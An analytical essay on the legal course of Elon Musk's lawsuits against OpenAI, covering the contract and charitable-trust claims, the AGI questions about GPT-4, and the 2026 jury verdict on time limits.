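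GPT-4 also complicates both sides' arguments. If it was AGI, as Musk claimed, OpenAI had the kind of safety reason for secrecy that Sutskever had described. OpenAI denied that GPT-4 was AGI, so to rely on his reasoning it would have had to argue that the model was close enough to be dangerous. That position is consistent, but selling access to the model makes it harder to defend.

Musk made none of these points in his public reply. On X, he offered to drop the lawsuit if OpenAI changed its name to "ClosedAI". NDTV's *Change Name To ClosedAI, Elon Musk Tells Sam Altman's OpenAI. Here's Why* reports that he also wrote "OpenAI needs to stop living a lie" and edited a picture of Altman so that the visitor's badge read "ClosedAI". InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails* reports that he did not address the allegations or the emails. He had an obvious answer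 to the "Yup" in the safety exception in his own complaint.

### The filing of 6 March

The next day, OpenAI argued its case in an application asking the court to class the suit as complex. "There is no Founding Agreement, or any agreement at all with Musk," Altman and Brockman wrote. They called the agreement a fiction Musk had invented to claim the rewards of a project he had abandoned, and said he contradicted himself about which documents recorded it.

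They also wrote that the complaint "nowhere alleges" that Musk made his early donations on condition that OpenAI follow "a specific business plan". That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 131, where Musk says he gave money "on the condition that OpenAI would remain a non-profit". A fairer objection is that he quotes no message from before September 2017 in which he stated this condition, and by then he had given more than $15 million.

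Altman and Brockman also summarized the alleged agreement inaccurately. They said Musk claimed a promise that OpenAI "would release all its AI publicly", but they left out the exception for safety. This omission makes Musk's "Yup" seem to contradict his lawsuit, although the two can be consistent if the exception is included.

OpenAI addressed GPT-4 in only four words. After quoting Musk's definition of AGI, "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human", it added in brackets "when it does not", denying that GPT-4 met even his broad definition, let alone OpenAI's stricter one. It gave no evidence, though an application about how to manage a case was hardly the place for it. The denial would have surprised few people. Metz and Ghaffary, reporting on the blog post that week, described AGI as a type of AI "that doesn't yet exist".

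Altman and Brockman focused more on Musk's motives. They wrote that he had seen OpenAI's progress and "now wants that success for himself", and that he had designed his demands to help a competitor. The accusation has some merit, because if a court ordered OpenAI to publish its technology, xAI could use it along with everyone else. Musk's promise to give any damages to charity would not change that. But a selfish motive is not normally a defence to a claim for breach of contract, so if OpenAI had made Musk a binding promise, he could enforce it even as a rival.

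In the filing, Altman and Brockman also warned that if the case reached discovery, the evidence would show that Musk had supported a for-profit OpenAI under his own control. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman's OpenAI comes out swinging against 'incoherent' and 'frivolous' Elon Musk*, took this to mean that OpenAI had more embarrassing emails to release. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, put the company's view of the lawsuit more bluntly: "If you can't innovate, litigate."

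### The demurrer

In the demurrer, filed on 27 March, OpenAI called the Founding Agreement "make-believe". Its lawyers argued that Musk had not shown a written, oral or implied contract, and so was suing on an agreement he could not "even plead into existence", as Local News Matters reported. The type of contract mattered because California law lets a defendant demur if the complaint does not make clear which of these the plaintiff is suing on. OpenAI also attacked the fiduciary and unfair competition claims, and said the complaint was so vague that everyone had to guess what it alleged, according to Law360.

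Musk replied in April that a contract can consist of several documents read together. He relied most on the certificate of incorporation, and cited an earlier case in which a corporate charter's terms had supported a claim for breach of contract. He also argued that whether the contract existed was a disputed question of fact, which the court should decide only after discovery, when both sides could present their evidence.

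His first argument is correct but incomplete. A court can combine terms from several documents, but at least one must contain a promise to Musk. The argument about timing is stronger, because whether people meant to bind themselves often depends on evidence of what they said and did.

However, Musk's own exhibits could hurt his case. California judges can read the documents attached to a complaint, and if these contradict the plaintiff's description of them, the documents prevail. Musk had attached the certificate, the June 2015 emails and the launch announcement, so OpenAI could point to the words "when applicable" in the certificate, or to Altman's suggestion that the founders keep discussing what to open-source, without introducing its own evidence.

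OpenAI could not do the same with the emails from its blog post. A judge ruling on a demurrer considers only the complaint, its exhibits and a narrow class of facts that courts accept without proof, such as official records. Private emails on a defendant's website do not ordinarily qualify. The judge might accept that OpenAI had published the post, but not that its contents were true. Musk's "Yup" could influence journalists and the public in March 2024, but a court would normally have considered it only at summary judgment, when a judge reviews the evidence to decide whether a trial is needed, or at trial.

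Even so, OpenAI's lawyers told the judge much the same story as the blog post. They described Musk as a disgruntled competitor, angry that Altman and Brockman had blocked his plan to take control. Local News Matters noted that some of the arguments fell outside the usual scope of such filings.

Local News Matters called a complete win for OpenAI unlikely. In disputes this complex, judges often dismiss some claims and let the rest proceed, and even after a full dismissal they may let the plaintiff amend the complaint. An amended complaint would have let Musk specify which messages made up his contract.

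### The motion to strike

As a backup to its request to dismiss, OpenAI asked the court to strike Musk's request for rulings on AGI. It also asked the court to strike his request for an order of specific performance based on those rulings, calling such an order "exorbitant and impractical."

OpenAI objected mainly to Musk's request that a judge decide whether Q*, an unfinished technology, amounted to AGI. Its lawyers wrote that "Musk does not even know what Q* is". They argued that the inquiry would be hypothetical and formless, and that courts exist to settle actual disputes.

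Musk answered that calling the technology "in development" assumed the point in dispute. He repeated his allegation that OpenAI's board would never declare AGI. If the label was enough to keep a court from examining the technology, OpenAI could avoid review indefinitely by continuing to use it.

Musk had a point, since OpenAI controlled the AGI label and had a financial reason to keep it, but he could not tell the judge what Q* was.

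OpenAI's objection was much weaker for GPT-4, which had been on the market for a year. Experts could have tested it and argued about the results in court, but the judge would still have had to choose between Musk's definition of AGI and OpenAI's. Musk asked the judge to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. He might have avoided the dispute over definitions by asking only for a ruling on whether OpenAI's directors had honestly considered that question.

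## Three disputed questions and how they fared after the withdrawal

Musk filed his second suit in the federal court for Northern California on 5 August 2024, and it went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Three of its 26 claims reached a jury in a trial that began on 27 April 2026: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. On 18 May the jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, but by then the case had produced far more evidence than the San Francisco court had seen.

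### Was there a promise Musk could enforce?

The contract claim, which led the 2024 complaint, did badly in federal court. According to OpenAI (2025), Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim for breach of an express contract before discovery. She let Musk try to prove an implied contract, one that a court infers from how people behaved. In October 2025 she made him choose between that claim and unjust enrichment, and he dropped the contract claim, so no jury considered whether there was a Founding Agreement.

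At a hearing in February 2025, the judge asked why Musk put tens of millions into OpenAI without a written contract. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported. That may explain why there was no document, but it doesn't show what the terms were. A San Francisco judge would have applied the same California contract law to many of the same emails, so the express contract claim was probably weak there too, though an implied contract claim might have survived the demurrer.

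Musk relied instead on a charitable trust, which, unlike a contract, needs no exchange. In California it needs property, a charitable purpose, and a donor who means to create a trust. The people who made a contract can enforce it, but the beneficiary of a charitable trust is the public, so the law traditionally leaves enforcement to the state attorney general. Musk did not sign the certificate of incorporation, which weakens a contract claim. The missing signature matters less to a trust claim, because the certificate is evidence of the purpose for which OpenAI held its donors' money.

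But Musk still needed a right to sue. California's Corporations Code gives that right to the charity, its officers and directors, the attorney general, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, including a right to get them back. Past directors such as Musk do not qualify. Membership did not help him either. Musk swore that he had been a member until he left the board, although the certificate provides for no members. OpenAI agreed that he had been a member, then argued that the law on charitable solicitations, on which he had relied in 2024, does not cover requests for money within a charity's own membership.

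In December 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's planned conversion to a for-profit until trial. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025, writing that "whether a charitable trust was created remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also offered a fast trial, because the public could suffer if the conversion was unlawful. She probably did see the trust question as a toss-up, though some observers read her ruling as encouragement for Musk. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, quoted in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, thought she seemed "very sympathetic to Musk" on whether OpenAI was misusing his gifts.

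The attorney general could have solved Musk's problem by letting him sue on the state's behalf. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had also worked for him, applied for this permission, known as relator status. The attorney general refused, and OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) says the parties received the decision on 14 April 2025. The refusal meant that Musk could sue only as a donor, if at all, but it was not a finding that OpenAI had kept to its charitable purpose.

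On 15 January 2026 the judge held that Musk could sue. Her reasoning, in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), draws on earlier California cases. In 1964 the California Supreme Court let people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust sue alongside the attorney general. In 2005 a California court allowed a donor who had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA to sue after the university did not fill it with a qualified person.

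OpenAI argued that the UCLA donor, unlike Musk, had kept a right to take the gift back. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the money would have gone to another University of California medical school, not to the donor. She also relied on the third edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, which allows the person who created a charitable trust to enforce it. The second edition had ruled this out, and OpenAI maintained that no California court had adopted the change. Her reading is reasonable, but a federal trial judge's reading does not bind California's courts.

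OpenAI also argued that Musk had given it nothing himself, because the roughly $38 million, including $12.7 million for office rent, came through Y Combinator's charity and donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund takes legal ownership of a gift, and the donor gets an immediate tax deduction but can then only recommend where the money should go. The judge rejected the argument, partly because accepting it would make a great many charitable gifts unenforceable.

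The judge left the hardest issue, whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, for trial. Under the Restatement, a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, does. Musk testified that he had attached two terms to his money: OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that these terms simply described its public mission, and that its tax filings reported no restricted gifts. Its motion does mention one gift with clear instructions. Musk gave some Teslas and named four employees to receive them, and they did.

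Musk's instructions about the money were much less clear. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes a 2015 text exchange in which Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk answered, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical," and said he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman wrote of a "pure play" nonprofit. These messages partly fill a gap in the 2024 complaint, which quoted no condition from before September 2017. Still, Musk was asking for a discussion, and he did not define the wrong direction in the lines his lawyers relied on.

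The most striking new evidence came from Brockman's private notes, which Musk called a diary. In September 2017, while Musk was negotiating for control, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social mission. He added that they could not say they were "committed to the non-profit", because if they switched to a b-corp three months later "then it was a lie". He thought converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

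These notes badly damage Brockman's credibility. They might also have supported a fraud claim, because in California it can be fraud to make a promise without intending to keep it. The judge had allowed Musk's fraud claims to go to trial, but they were not among the three on the verdict form. The notes are weaker evidence of a trust. Musk stopped his quarterly $5 million payments in 2017, and after leaving the board he gave just under $10 million, all for rent. The founders' statements to him in 2015 and 2016, before he made most of his donations, therefore matter more. Brockman's reluctance to say he was committed could also mean he believed he had not yet promised anything.

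In March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, learned of Altman's commercial plans and wondered in an internal email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no part in the donations and could not know their terms, but his email suggests that he saw the same tension that Musk later sued over.

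At trial Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all its employees, to the for-profit arm. The defence answered that the nonprofit's stake in that arm was now worth about $200 billion. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk's money came with no conditions. To settle this, a judge or jury would have to decide what terms, if any, came with the money when Musk gave it, and a higher court would have to confirm that a donor can sue over them.

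### Was GPT-4 AGI, and who decides?

The federal trial did not help answer this question, because none of the three claims depended on whether a model was AGI and the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety. The answer depends on the definition of AGI and on evidence from outside the courtroom.

In paragraph 17 of the 2024 complaint, Musk defines AGI as a system "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". GPT-4's exam results, which ranged from law to wine, fit "a wide variety of tasks" well, but "like a human" is harder to apply. Musk has a respectable argument that GPT-4 qualifies if the phrase means scoring about as well as people on many separate tests, but not if it means doing what a person does in a job, such as working on something for days and correcting mistakes along the way. A judge could have used this definition to rule either way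 on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

OpenAI's stricter definition of AGI, which Musk quotes in paragraph 69, is easier to test because it requires autonomy and beating humans at most economically valuable work. GPT-4 mostly answered prompts, and its exam scores didn't show that it could do people's jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested paid work more directly by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

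GPT-4 was by then more than two and a half years old, and the leading agents used much newer models. Judging by their results, GPT-4 would almost certainly have done no better. Progress has been fast since then, and in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is still less than half of the projects, and the index covers only remote work. GPT-4 was therefore far from AGI by OpenAI's definition.

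The stricter definition was also the relevant one. Musk wanted a ruling on what Microsoft's license covered, and a court would normally start with the meaning that the parties to the license had given the term. His broader definition might have mattered to the Founding Agreement, if he could have proved that the agreement existed, but it could not change a deal between OpenAI and Microsoft.

OpenAI and Microsoft have since made the question much less important. Under the October 2025 deal that created the expert panel, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Microsoft also received a stake of about 27% in the for-profit company in that restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). The two companies changed the terms again in April 2026, and OpenAI's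 revenue payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 regardless of what OpenAI's technology achieves.

A finding of AGI would therefore no longer take OpenAI's models away from Microsoft, as Musk had wanted the court's finding to do in 2024. He had feared that OpenAI's board would protect Microsoft by never declaring AGI. Instead, the companies agreed to remove most of the consequences of declaring it. Musk was wrong about GPT-4 under the definition that applied, but he was right that the AGI exclusion depended on OpenAI's willingness to keep it.

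### Did Musk sue in time?

According to FindLaw, the deadline was three years for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. Under California's discovery rule, each period starts when the plaintiff learns of the wrong or has reason to suspect it, which may be after the wrong happens. A claim was therefore too late if Musk knew of the wrong, or had reason to suspect it, more than that many years before he filed.

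| Claim | Time limit | Cut-off, counting from the federal suit (5 August 2024) | Cut-off, counting from the state suit (29 February 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | 5 August 2021 | End of February 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | 5 August 2022 | End of February 2022 |

The jury found that Musk knew about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, according to *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026). That made both claims late, since the cut-off for unjust enrichment was a year after that date.

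Plenty of evidence supported this finding. Musk had testified that he felt "tricked" in 2017. Altman sent him a draft term sheet for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, but once the arm was public he wanted it known that he had no stake in it. Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment in July 2019. In September 2020, after the GPT-3 license, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft", which strongly suggests that he already suspected something had gone wrong.

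Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he understood the full extent of the change only when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became known, in late 2022 or early 2023. Some evidence supported him. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit", while the actual cap on their returns was more than $250 billion. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or told him that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved. Subburam (2026), in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*, a blog post written partly with AI, says Musk also testified that Altman had reassured him by text after he complained in 2020. But under the discovery rule, a plaintiff needs only reason to suspect, not full knowledge, for the limitations period to start, and a person who suspects something is expected to investigate.

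Withdrawing the state suit probably made no difference to this result. It moved the cut-off date under the three-year limit by just over five months, from the end of February 2021 to 5 August 2021. The one major event in the court's chronology for those months is Microsoft's further investment of $2 billion in March 2021. The evidence about what Musk knew in 2017, 2019 and 2020 concerns a period before both cut-off dates. His 2024 complaint shows, in paragraphs 67 and 68, that he knew about the for-profit arm in 2019. The jury did not say exactly when he knew enough, so this is not certain, but nothing suggests that it was during those five months.

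Courts sometimes pause the limitations period while a plaintiff pursues the same grievance elsewhere. In the January 2026 order, Musk's arguments on timing concerned when he discovered the wrong, not the time he had spent in state court. A pause would not have helped him much, because the state suit lasted only 103 days. Adding those days would move the three-year cut-off back to 24 April 2021, which is still after Microsoft's March 2021 investment.

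The change in Musk's argument may have hurt him more than the delay. In the state suit, he accepted the original for-profit arm and dated OpenAI's breaches to 2023. California generally allows two years from the breach to sue on an unwritten contract and four on a written one, so by his account the contract claim was in time. In the federal trial, his lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" after creating the for-profit arm in 2019, which gave OpenAI good reason to ask what Musk had known that year. The state suit's narrower argument might have fared better on timing, but it depended on a contract that Musk had been unable to establish.

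The jurors took less than two hours. According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, they answered "yes" to Question 1, on whether the trust claim was too late, and to Question 3, which asked the same about unjust enrichment. They then had to skip the other questions on the verdict form, including whether anyone had breached a trust and whether Microsoft had helped. The Daily Journal reported that they never got past the first question, but The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), like Chakraborty, refers to more than one question on the deadline.

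The verdict was only advisory, so the decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers. Before trial, she had twice declined to rule on the deadline because the two sides disagreed about the facts. Now she said that substantial evidence supported the jurors' conclusion, which was why she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". She was talking about the deadline, but some reports quoted little more than those last words, which can make it sound as if she thought the whole case worthless.

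Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called it a "substantive" decision and said Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Both overstated what the result meant. Deadlines exist partly because memories fade and people build on what they think is settled, so this was more than a technicality. But the jurors found only that Musk had sued too late, and they did not have to explain why on the verdict form.

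The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had met the filing deadline was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The advisory jury adds a complication. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern, told Bloomberg Law that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit would therefore have to review the judge's own findings, and she had promised only a brief written ruling.

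*Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that by 26 May 2026 Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the federal suit, on claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had broken competition law.
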